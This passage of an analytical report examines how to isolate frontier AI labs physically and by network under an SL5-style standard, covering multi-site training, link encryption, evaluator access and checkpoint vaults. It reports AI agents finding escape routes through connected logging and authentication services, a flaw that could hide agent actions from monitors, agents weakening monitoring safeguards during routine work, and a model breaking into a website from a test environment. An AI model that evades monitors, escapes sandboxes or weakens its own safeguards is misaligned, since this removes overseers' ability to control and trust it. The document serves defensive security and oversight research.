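| No remote access for staff | Removes a main route in | Removes one route out |
| Full physical separation | Ends remote theft, but not theft by insiders | Ends direct contact with outside systems |

Theft of a model's weights mainly deprives the developer and its country of an advantage, while a misbehaving agent harms strangers. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations since July about unauthorized activity linked to its agents, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), which cites Reuters. Public incidents like these embarrass a developer immediately, while a secret theft may never do so. That could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their models' internet access within months, while the stricter protections for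 weights are still mostly plans.

### The services that stayed connected

After July, OpenAI reduced the connections through which a model might reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication services. It then had teams of agents, running on its models with the strongest hacking skills, attack its research environment. According to Business Standard, OpenAI found that the agents discovered vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of these services, which gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI says it has since installed software fixes, tightened the network restrictions and told the vendors about the vulnerabilities.

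These exercises tested the defenses harder than most real attacks would. The agents worked on isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure and had code and configuration details that an outsider would first have to steal. OpenAI says the agents found no route they could easily use while evading its monitors, and Diario TI relays that they found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. Still, OpenAI expects future models to find flaws unknown today.

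OpenAI's assurance also depends on how well its monitors work. In October, the AI safety research organizations METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to Diario TI.

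This is bad news for designs that are almost isolated. Developers tend to keep exactly these services connected, because a cluster can't run without a way to log people in and measure what the machines are doing. The risks combine in the same way as independent routes of theft. If each of *n* connected services has a chance *p* of containing a usable flaw, then

P(at least one way out) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

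| Chance of a usable flaw in each service | 10 services | 3 services | 1 service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 20% | 89% | 49% | 20% |
| 2% | 18% | 6% | 2% |

The probabilities are invented, but "almost every one" suggests that OpenAI's services were near the top row before the fixes. In that row, cutting ten services to three achieves almost nothing, because having fewer links helps mainly when each link is already hard to attack. The developer has to make the remaining links much harder to attack or remove them all.

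A developer could do a good deal without full separation. It could send metrics and logs out through a one-way data diode, so an agent that got a message out that way would receive no reply and could not browse or log in to a website. The agent might still send something harmful to the machine that collects the logs. The developer could also move authentication inside the isolated network. RAND's SL4 benchmark already points in this direction with its strict rules for the hardware on outside links.

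### What a physical gap would add

With full physical separation, exploiting a flaw in a logging service would give access only to other machines on the same isolated network. This would help protect against both foreign hackers and escaping agents, because neither would have an outside connection to exploit. The developer would also depend less on stopping a run within minutes, since an agent that broke out of its sandbox at night would still be inside the site in the morning.

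An agent that escapes its sandbox on an air-gapped network could still tamper with training code, other models or the monitoring system. OpenAI's attacking agents escaped virtual machines and passed information between machines that were supposed to be separate, and an air gap around the site would prevent neither. The developer would still need to separate systems inside the network and monitor what its models do.

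Engineers also have to take code the model wrote, and eventually its weights, off the site. A misaligned model could put a flaw in that code, which would take effect on a connected computer if reviewers approved the code without catching it. New data has to come in as well, because a stored copy of the web goes out of date, and each new batch of pages may contain text written to manipulate a model. People can also undo the separation by accident, as they do on classified networks.

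The SL5 Standard's draft has no measures specific to misaligned models, though it says its defenses against states overlap with those a developer would need against such models. The overlap is substantial in places, such as the confined environments for experiments a model runs by itself and the signed-code rule in the Weight Enclaves. But a misaligned model that staff used on the isolated outer network would already be past the defenses that keep a foreign intelligence service out.

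A recent incident at OpenAI suggests that this case needs its own rules. In early October, two of the company's agents weakened monitoring safeguards during ordinary internal programming work, according to Clubic. OpenAI said the agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do so. An air gap would not have stopped them, because they were doing their assigned work on systems they were allowed to use.

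## Training across several data centers

A cluster with no route to the internet may still have a very fast cable to another cluster hundreds of miles away. Developers increasingly want such cables because their largest training runs are outgrowing the electricity one site can easily get. But a cable fast enough to join two clusters in one run could also carry a copy of the whole model off the site in under a second.

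### Why developers spread out a run

The main reason to spread training across several data centers is power. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, American grid operators took more than 55 months to process requests to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more. Utilities hesitate to build transmission lines for a single very large customer that might go bankrupt, and even the strongest American power lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. A developer can more easily find a few hundred megawatts at each of several places, for example beside gas plants that run mainly at times of peak demand.

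Chips also arrive in stages. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that each new generation needs such different power and cooling that he doesn't want to build everything to one design (Patel, in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*). A company that builds this way ends up with older and newer clusters in different places, and has to link them if it wants to use them all for one model.

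Microsoft has publicly gone furthest in linking data centers for training. In November 2025 it announced that its new Fairwater data center near Atlanta was connected to the first Fairwater site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says large training jobs are quickly outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. The company added 120,000 miles of optical fiber in a year for a network reserved for AI. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says a customer can run one training job across all the sites, and Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* lists OpenAI among the network's users. OpenAI has also planned very large single sites, such as the one in Abilene, Texas.

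Google has trained across data centers for longer. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, describes how Google put one copy of a model in each "superpod", a large group of its chips, and synchronized the copies within and across data centers. In an older forecast, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected four Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, up to about 50 miles apart, to work as a one-gigawatt training cluster by 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google introduced a network called Virgo in 2026 for workloads too big for one data center.

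### What crosses the cables

Usually each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. After each batch, it computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how to change that weight to reduce the error. The sites combine their gradients and all make the same change. In this standard method, called synchronous training, the sites exchange gradients about as large as the model at every step, so one slow link makes every chip at every site wait.

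Epoch AI calculated the network requirements for a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. The run trains a 72-trillion-parameter model in about 1.8 million steps of roughly five seconds each. To keep waiting below 5 percent of training time, the sites must finish each exchange of data within a quarter of a second. Light travels the length of the fiber in only 24 milliseconds, so distance isn't the obstacle, but each link has to carry 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second in both directions.

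Epoch estimates that such a network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. On a smaller scale, NVIDIA has already trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart at over 96 percent of single-site speed, though with only about 3,000 chips in total.

The table applies the earlier formula, size divided by link speed, to a two-terabyte model.

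| Link | Speed | Time to carry away 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's hypothetical network | 6 petabits per second | 0.003 seconds |
| Microsoft's network between neighboring Fairwater buildings | 1 petabit per second | 0.016 seconds |
| Two sites 52 miles apart, owned by the company WhiteFiber | 111 terabits per second | 0.14 seconds |
| Google DeepMind's low-communication test | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | 53 minutes to 2.2 hours |
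| A cap meant to stop theft | 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

The WhiteFiber figure comes from DriveNets (2026), which supplied the network equipment and has an interest in reporting impressive numbers. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, gave the petabit figure to Patel. Microsoft's two announcements don't include a speed for the link between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

The SL5 Standard's cap on outgoing data can't work on the fast links between training sites. At 100 terabits per second, a two-terabyte model crosses in 0.16 seconds. A thief using a thousandth of that capacity, which engineers might not notice, would copy the model in under three minutes. If the links were capped at 1 megabit per second, the sites would need half a year to exchange a single gradient.

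A dedicated cable between data centers runs only to the developer's other site, so a thief using it to steal data would have to tap the fiber and defeat its encryption, or take over a machine at the far end. The cable is therefore much less dangerous than an internet connection of the same speed, but its safety depends on the encryption and on the guards at both ends.

### Encrypting the links

The SL5 Standard accepts this dependence for its wider network and requires the paired encryptors to come from different makers. There is a good historical reason for this rule. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, and rigged machines so that the agencies could read the messages. Using two makers protects against this unless both use the same flawed chip or software library.

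Some of the cables between sites belong to other companies. Casper (2026), in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic*, reports that the network company Zayo will build and operate more than 8,000 miles of new fiber, with Nvidia as a customer, and offer the remaining capacity to others. Inside a campus, a developer can run cable through a protected conduit that makes tampering difficult or obvious. Thiergart and colleagues require such a conduit for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves the secured area, even when it is encrypted, but this would hardly be practical over the 700 miles between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

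Faster links are harder to encrypt. Suppose one encryptor handles 400 gigabits per second. A 100-terabit link would then need 250 of them side by side, or 1,000 devices in total with two in series at each end. Each of Epoch's 6-petabit links would need 60,000. An encryptor should block all traffic when it fails, so a fault in one could stall the whole training run, and Thiergart and colleagues list the design of backups as an unsolved problem.

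The draft bars network links between Weight Enclaves, where training has to happen, while it remains unclear whether encryption can secure long-distance links against the strongest states. This means the wider network's encrypted links can't carry gradients from one enclave to another. Thiergart and colleagues say the ban could make training across distant sites infeasible, and that they would change it if evidence showed the links were safe.

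This caution is reasonable for a standard aimed at OC5 attackers. Cryptographers have strong reasons to trust modern ciphers, but spies usually attack the keys, the devices or the people who run them. Few people outside intelligence agencies know how often such attacks succeed, so private companies are poorly placed to judge the risk alone.

### Synchronizing less often

Sites that exchange data less often need slower links. The best-known way to do this is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers developed. It works in rounds:

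1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ, and trains by itself for H steps on its own data.
2. Site *m* ends up with weights θₘ and calculates how far it has moved: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
3. The M sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
4. A second optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates θ. It uses momentum, which means it partly continues in the direction of earlier rounds. This gives a much better model than simply averaging the sites' weights.
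5. Every site takes the new θ and begins the next round.

The sites now exchange data once every H steps, which cuts total traffic by a factor of H, but the traffic still arrives in large bursts. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, evens it out by dividing the weights into fragments and exchanging one fragment at a time while training continues.

In both versions, a broken or slow site still holds up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a central program that collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for late ones, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that drops out takes the current model weights when it returns. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, eight groups of chips using this method spent 88 percent of their time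 on useful training, compared with 58 percent for the standard method.

The models performed about as well as those trained the standard way. In runs without failures, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for standard training. The results were similar for models of up to 9 billion parameters, with about a hundredth of the bandwidth of standard training. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, a speed that ordinary connections between data centers can provide.

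These models are far smaller than frontier models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the 12-billion-parameter model. Douillard and colleagues argue that the method performs better relative to standard training as models grow, and their results so far fit that claim. But nobody has published a test near a trillion parameters.

Low-communication training still doesn't make a cap useful. If a link is just fast enough for the updates, then

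time to steal the model = time between updates / update size as a share of the model

In the Google tests, every fragment of the model crossed the link once in 24 steps. At Epoch's five seconds per step, the whole model would cross every two minutes, so a link just large enough for this traffic could also leak the model in two minutes. To stretch the theft to 100 days, the sites would have to exchange updates once a day, each compressed to 1 percent of the model's size. A day contains about 17,000 steps, far more than the 24 in Google's tests. If a thief needs only a tenth of the data, as RAND recommends assuming, the theft would take ten days instead of 100.

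Low-communication training helps much more with encryption. One pair of encryptors at each end can handle a 5-gigabit link, so a company could afford to buy the best devices available and inspect them closely.

Decoupled DiLoCo also has a security drawback. The fragments it sends are pieces of the model itself, so a spy who records the encrypted traffic and later decrypts it needs only one full cycle, two terabytes, to rebuild a two-terabyte model. In synchronous training, the traffic is mostly gradients, so the spy would need the starting weights and about 3.6 million terabytes of recordings, based on Epoch's 1.8 million steps. A developer using Decoupled DiLoCo could reduce the risk by sending only the changes to each fragment.

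### Carrying updates on drives

Thiergart and colleagues mention the speculative idea of reinforcement learning at several sites that exchange gradients on encrypted drives once a day. Two terabytes a day equals a link of only 185 megabits per second, and a courier could easily fly between Wisconsin and Atlanta every day. But a 100-day run would have 100 exchanges instead of Epoch's 1.8 million.

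Reinforcement learning may tolerate this better than pre-training, because much of the computing goes into the model's attempts at tasks, which many machines can generate independently. In 2025 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, by having computers around the world generate the attempts while a central cluster updated the weights. With daily deliveries, though, the remote sites would be using a model up to a day old, and nobody has shown how much that would degrade a frontier model.

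The drives would also need strict handling. If two sites each sent the other two terabytes a day, 60 terabytes a month would leave each building, 1,200 times the limit in RAND's SL5 benchmark. An intercepted gradient is of little use on its own, but a drive with updated weights contains the whole model. The developer would have to keep the decryption keys away from the couriers, for instance in hardware that never leaves the receiving enclave.

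### What a single-site rule would cost

The simplest solution is to train in one place, which could mean a single building or a whole campus. The SL5 Standard limits each enclave to one facility, but it also has rules for enclave traffic between buildings, so it may allow a fenced campus with several buildings. In that case, Microsoft's petabit network between neighboring buildings might be acceptable, but Microsoft's link to Wisconsin would not be.

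The earlier formula for the months a theft saves also gives a rough estimate of how many months the developer falls behind. The gain is now the size of a competitor's run divided by the size of the developer's own.

For now, the delay from training at a single site looks small. The linked Fairwater sites will have a little over 2 gigawatts in total, according to Patel. Epoch AI lists single sites that companies were planning in 2025, including Abilene at 1.2 gigawatts, xAI's Colossus in Memphis at 1.5 and a Wyoming campus at 1.8. A developer using the smallest of these would finish about two months later than one training on 2 gigawatts, and a developer using the largest would finish less than a month later.

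The disadvantage of training at a single site grows if training reaches 10 gigawatts, which Epoch projected for the end of the decade. The table compares training at a single site with a competitor's 10-gigawatt run that is spread over many sites and finishes in 100 days.

| Size of the single site | Days to complete the same run | Months behind with a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 1,000 | 10 |
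| 2 gigawatts | 500 | 7 |
| 5 gigawatts | 200 | 3 |
| 10 gigawatts | 100 | 0 |

These figures probably overstate the delay. Epoch expects much of the computing to go into generating training data and reinforcement learning attempts rather than pre-training. Other sites could do that work in their own enclaves, using a copy of the model delivered on a drive, and send the results back the same way. If half of the 10 gigawatts went to such work, a developer with a 2-gigawatt main site would be about four months behind instead of seven.

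A single site is also easier to guard, and easier to run because it has no long-distance links to fail. Epoch expects companies to prefer large campuses as long as they can find the power, and the builders of the Wyoming campus designed it to grow to 10 gigawatts. But a saboteur or a long power cut at a single site could stop all the work there at once.

Timing may be the biggest obstacle. If a developer applied for a very large grid connection at the end of 2026 and waited the usual 55 months, it would be connected in the middle of 2031, well after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. It could generate its own power in the meantime, but in 2025 Epoch knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation. A developer that wants the option of training its best model at one isolated site therefore has to choose a site with room and power to grow long before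 it decides whether to isolate it.

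## Access for outside evaluators and safety researchers

Evaluators from governments, nonprofits and universities test frontier models for dangerous abilities and for signs that a model is working against its developers. Most of them work remotely, which becomes impossible when a developer moves its best model to an air-gapped site.

### Who examines frontier models now

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, test models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign these agreements, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Nonprofits do much of the other outside evaluation. METR measures what models can do and reviews companies' risk assessments, while Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers.

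University groups mostly use the same public interface as customers, so they see only a released model's answers, with its safeguards on. Selected testers get more access. OpenAI gave outside laboratories secure access to early checkpoints of GPT-5, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that covered pre-release checkpoints.

A few outside evaluators also see a model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could publish. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR also read unredacted internal documents and interviewed key employees.

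Outside evaluators have rarely worked on site, and only for short periods. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher investigated at OpenAI. They had two days there at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Evaluators increasingly want to see models before they are finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the behavior behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught it. Some of the most serious risks come from a developer's internal use of a model long before release, and others depend on whether the company's monitors work. In a separate proposal, Apollo Research asks for access to intermediate checkpoints, training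 data, reward signals and records of what the model did during training, nearly all of which would be inside the air gap.

### What changes on an isolated network

Under Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 Standard, evaluators could no longer log in remotely. Each visitor would have to pass the company's vetting or work under constant escort. The standard also bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing from the rooms where they would work, so a visitor who found a strange transcript couldn't show it to a colleague elsewhere.

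The evaluators' test questions would have to pass the staging area's filter for text written to manipulate a model. Much of safety testing uses such text, because evaluators try to get the model to break its rules. The filter would hold back many of their best questions until a person released them.

Isolation would also make analysis harder. Mother Jones reported that the Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they gave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. On an isolated site, investigators would have to use the developer's own models, perhaps including the one under investigation, or bring in an open model through the staging area.

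Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR wants private interviews with staff. Interviews couldn't be private in rooms where an escort listens and the company logs what visitors do. The evaluators could meet employees elsewhere, but couldn't consult the protected documents there.

The developer would have to check the evaluators' notes and data before any of it left the site. This is a reasonable precaution against theft, but the developer would read the findings about its own models first and could delay them by reviewing slowly.

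Isolation would also remove some dangers. An evaluator's login is one more way into a developer's systems, and small nonprofits are easier targets than large companies. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators also make mistakes. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model had broken into a real website from an outside test environment that was accidentally connected to the internet.

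### A two-week evaluation

Suppose four evaluators have ten working days to find out whether a new model would sabotage its developer's research. They want to give it several hundred tasks, read its reasoning and run one experiment on its internal calculations. The durations below are invented, but the steps follow from the SL5 Standard's rules and RAND's advice on outgoing data.

| Stage | Days with remote access | Days on the isolated site |
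|---|---|---|
| Accounts, briefing and setup | 1 | 1 |
| Waiting for screeners to release software and questions | 0 | 2 |
| Testing and reading the records | 8 | 5 |
| Writing up | 1 | 1 |
| Preparing the results for security review | 0 | 1 |

The four evaluators lose three of their eight days of testing. They also wait while the company vets them before the visit and while reviewers release their data afterward. If they had their own room, two authorized employees would have to be there the whole time, taking up 160 hours of the company's most trusted staff's time.

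The lost days matter because evaluators seldom know at the start what to look for. They notice something odd in one transcript, write new tasks to provoke it again and read the resulting transcripts. They could still do this on the isolated site with tasks they wrote there, since the screening applies to data from outside. The draft also lets people run experimental code in confined environments on the outer network without full review.

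The experiment on the model's internals would be hindered most. It needs direct access to the weights, so every version of the code would have to be tested and signed before it ran in a Weight Enclave. At one day per version, the team would get at most five attempts, as many as a researcher with an ordinary interactive session might make in a morning.

Evaluators could avoid the two-day wait by submitting everything weeks ahead, or by leaving approved software on site for the next visit. Longer stays also help because delays take up a smaller share of the time. Three lost days are under 4 percent of a four-month assignment, but they would have taken up all of the Hugging Face investigators' first visit.

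### The company's own safety researchers

The ban on interactive coding would affect the developer's interpretability researchers every day. They try to find out what a model is computing and why, which might reveal a goal that its answers don't show. In a typical study, they record the numbers inside the network while the model reads a text, look for a pattern that corresponds to some concept, then change that pattern and watch how the answer changes. They choose each experiment based on the last result, so a day's wait between steps slows the whole study.

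A company could make access easier by approving a general tool once and letting researchers adjust its settings, such as which layer of the network to examine. But a tool flexible enough for research might also help someone steal data. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the current security features of AI chips can't stop an attacker from getting data out by combining operations that are each authorized.

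Researchers could also develop their methods on weaker models, which the draft allows outside the enclaves, and use enclave time only to confirm the results. That would work for general techniques but less well for behavior that appears only in the strongest model, which they most need to understand.

### Does isolation weaken outside scrutiny?

A developer that isolates its best model decides which outsiders can enter the building to test it. University groups that now buy access like any other customer would lose it, as would critics the company dislikes. If the company used the model only for its own research, as the SL5 Standard expects, there would be no public version for others to test. Only a few dozen employees and invited guests might then know what the world's most capable AI system could do.

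Security would also give the developer a respectable reason to refuse evaluators' requests. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI already lets OpenAI withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavorable. Evaluators can't easily judge whether a security objection is genuine, and an isolated site would give the developer many more occasions to raise one.

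However, most of the limits that evaluators face today come from contracts. At OpenAI, none of the outside assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An air gap doesn't require that restriction, since an evaluator working on site could read the messages like any employee. Companies can already prevent thorough scrutiny on a connected site, and they could allow it on an isolated one, though it would take longer.

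### Evaluators who work inside the company

The best reply to the objection is to have evaluators work on site for months, with company computers and nearly the same access as employees. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to such "embedded" evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

Anthropic's arrangement with outside evaluators began on October 15. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it shows the information to outsiders, who publish their evidence and conclusions. A month later, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of OpenAI's agreements.

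| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed models and periods, including training records and early checkpoints | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts |
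| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo can explain their effect | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only internally |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised. OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but sees an apparent retreat from the pledge. In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects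 to deepen the relationships over time.

An air gap would disrupt these arrangements less than any other form of outside testing. The evaluators already use the developer's computers and offices, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure on-site environment in its protocol. The main changes would be keeping the computers in the guarded rooms and requiring evaluators to have escorts or the highest vetting level.

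The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger problem, because it would cover any model that never left an isolated site. OpenAI will give Transluce's complete findings to a safety committee of its foundation's board, so somebody outside management would see them, but the public wouldn't.

An isolated site could host only a few teams, so it would matter more who chose and paid them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security as well as conflicts of interest. A company that vets its own evaluators can reject a difficult one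 and cite security as the reason. An independent body could do the vetting instead.

Anthropic has compared its scheme to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those inspectors have legal authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and the company could end the arrangement after an unwelcome report.

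Employees who talk to evaluators would also need protection. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. That fear would do more damage on an isolated site, where outsiders can discover little for themselves.

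### Government testers and query interfaces

Government testers could enter an isolated site more easily than academics could. Some already hold clearances, and their agencies know how to handle secrets. They could also test a model's ability to help with weapons without the company sharing dangerous results with private groups.

But they usually can't publish all they find, and a government that wanted the model for its own use might not judge it neutrally. A US site might also exclude British testers. The June 2026 rule that required a license for any foreign person to use two Anthropic models shows how suddenly that could happen.

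Another option is an interface that passes questions to the model and returns its answers while the weights stay in the enclave. The SL5 Standard permits such an interface between the enclave and the outer network, which can include distant offices connected by encrypted links. A developer could therefore set up a room for evaluators in another city, or perhaps at a government institute, if the room met the building rules.

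The interface would have to return the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Removing the reasoning to save capacity, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest, would defeat much of the purpose for Apollo Research, which wants to know whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its developers.

This requires little bandwidth. An evaluation of 10,000 test runs, each 50,000 tokens long, would come to two gigabytes of text at about four bytes per token. A link capped at 1 megabit per second could carry that in about four and a half hours. Developers could therefore keep the full reasoning available to evaluators even if they removed it from everyday use.

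The same link would be too slow to carry a record of the model's internal calculations. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, a 50,000-token run generates 100 gigabytes, which would take more than nine days to send. A query interface can therefore serve evaluators who study what a model writes, but those who study its internals would have to run their analysis inside the enclave, under the same signing rules as the company's own researchers.

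## Partial isolation: vaults, late-stage isolation and capped outbound links

Full isolation slows everyone who works on a model, including the outsiders who test it. A developer could instead isolate only its saved weights or only the last phase of training, or it could keep its cluster connected and let data out very slowly. All three are less disruptive, but each leaves a thief a way to get the weights.

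### Checkpoint vaults

A checkpoint vault is storage with no outside connection that holds weights nobody is using. The training cluster saves a checkpoint as usual, and a one-way link or a guarded drive carries it into the vault. The vault encrypts the file and records its cryptographic fingerprint, and the cluster deletes its own copy. When a researcher needs the checkpoint again, two people must approve the request, and each can hold part of the decryption key.

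A vault mainly protects against the theft of a forgotten copy of the weights. A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 of them, and researchers make more copies for experiments. A thief needs only one recent copy that someone stored carelessly. RAND estimated that even a crime syndicate would have a 40 to 60 percent chance of finding a less secure copy of a typical company's weights.

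The vault also protects against tampering, because an intruder who altered a model in service couldn't alter the stored copy. The developer would still have to notice the change. Anthropic (2026) has built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its live service come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which has so far revealed one rare and harmless fault.

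A vault can't protect weights that a run is using. They stay in the accelerators' memory throughout the run, and an intruder who controls the servers may be able to copy them. The cluster also needs quick access to its newest checkpoint, because it restarts from that file after a hardware failure. If the cluster failed once an hour and two people took 20 minutes to approve each restart, the run would lose eight hours a day. The developer would therefore leave the newest checkpoint, the one a thief wants most, outside the vault.

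Once a model is released, the servers that answer customers also hold its weights, so the vault protects only models that are out of use. Most of these are old. The main exceptions are finished models awaiting release and versions without safety training, which don't refuse dangerous requests.

At two terabytes each, 2,160 checkpoints take up about 4.3 petabytes, or less than $100,000 of disks at $20 a terabyte. Training checkpoints also hold the optimizer's state, which can make them several times larger, but storing them would still cost little compared with a training run. Waiting for approvals is a bigger drawback, especially for safety researchers who compare many checkpoints to find out when a behavior first appeared.

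A developer could cut requests by letting staff query stored models through an interface instead of giving them the files. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's safety targets, lists a pilot of this among its candidate projects. All staff, including those doing research and training, would have used interfaces instead of raw weights, but Anthropic chose two other projects.

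Anthropic already applies several of a vault's rules to connected systems. In its February 2026 risk report, it said that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights, that only approved company devices can log in to the systems that hold them, and that technical controls stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session is useful. These rules make theft harder, but a remote attacker still has a network path to the weights.

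### Late-stage isolation

With late-stage isolation, a developer trains a model on connected clusters until it is close to being dangerous, then moves the latest checkpoint to an isolated site for the rest of its training. The transfer is simple because the weights only have to go into the site, not out of it. The site can be smaller than one that hosts the whole run. It should have its own hardware, because disconnecting the cluster used for the earlier training would leave any implants in place.

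A thief can still take the last checkpoint saved before training moves into isolation. The value of that checkpoint depends on how much the remaining training adds and how much it would cost the thief to repeat that training.

The late phase of training DeepSeek's R1 models added a lot for little money. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised a pre-trained model's score on a hard mathematics competition from about 16 percent to 71 percent. It later said that training R1 cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying model. Isolating only the last phase would have achieved very little, because a thief with the pre-trained model and a similar method could have repeated that phase for about a twentieth of what the original training cost.

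Developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training. xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. This strengthens the case for late-stage isolation, because someone who steals the pre-trained model now has much more work left to do.

In the earlier example of a rival with few chips, the leader's final run uses 20 units of computing, while the rival has 10 units a year and methods half as efficient. The table shows how long the rival would need to finish training a stolen checkpoint if it used all its computers for that alone.

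| Share of the run's computing behind the gap | Units the rival needs to finish the model | Time at full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 2.4 months |
| 25% | 10 | 12 months |
| 50% | 20 | 24 months |
| 100% (full isolation) | 40 | 48 months |

The real delays would probably be shorter. Training usually has diminishing returns, so a rival that did half the remaining work would get more than half the benefit. Once the model was on sale, the rival could also distill its answers, and starting from the model's own pre-trained weights should make that easier. But a stolen pre-trained checkpoint is less useful if the rival can download an open model that is only a few months behind.

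Different dangerous abilities probably come from different phases of training. Pre-training gives a model most of its knowledge, including its knowledge of biology and chemistry. Reinforcement learning mostly teaches it to use that knowledge in tasks with many steps, such as finding a software flaw, writing code to exploit it and trying again when the code fails. If that is right, isolating reinforcement learning protects hacking ability better than it protects knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can check by running the same tests on its checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

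However, tests can't determine exactly when to move a model into isolation. A test shows that a model has passed a dangerous threshold only after this has happened on a connected cluster, so the developer has to move the model earlier and leave a margin for abilities the tests miss. Tests can also saturate, meaning they no longer tell strong models apart. This has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary.

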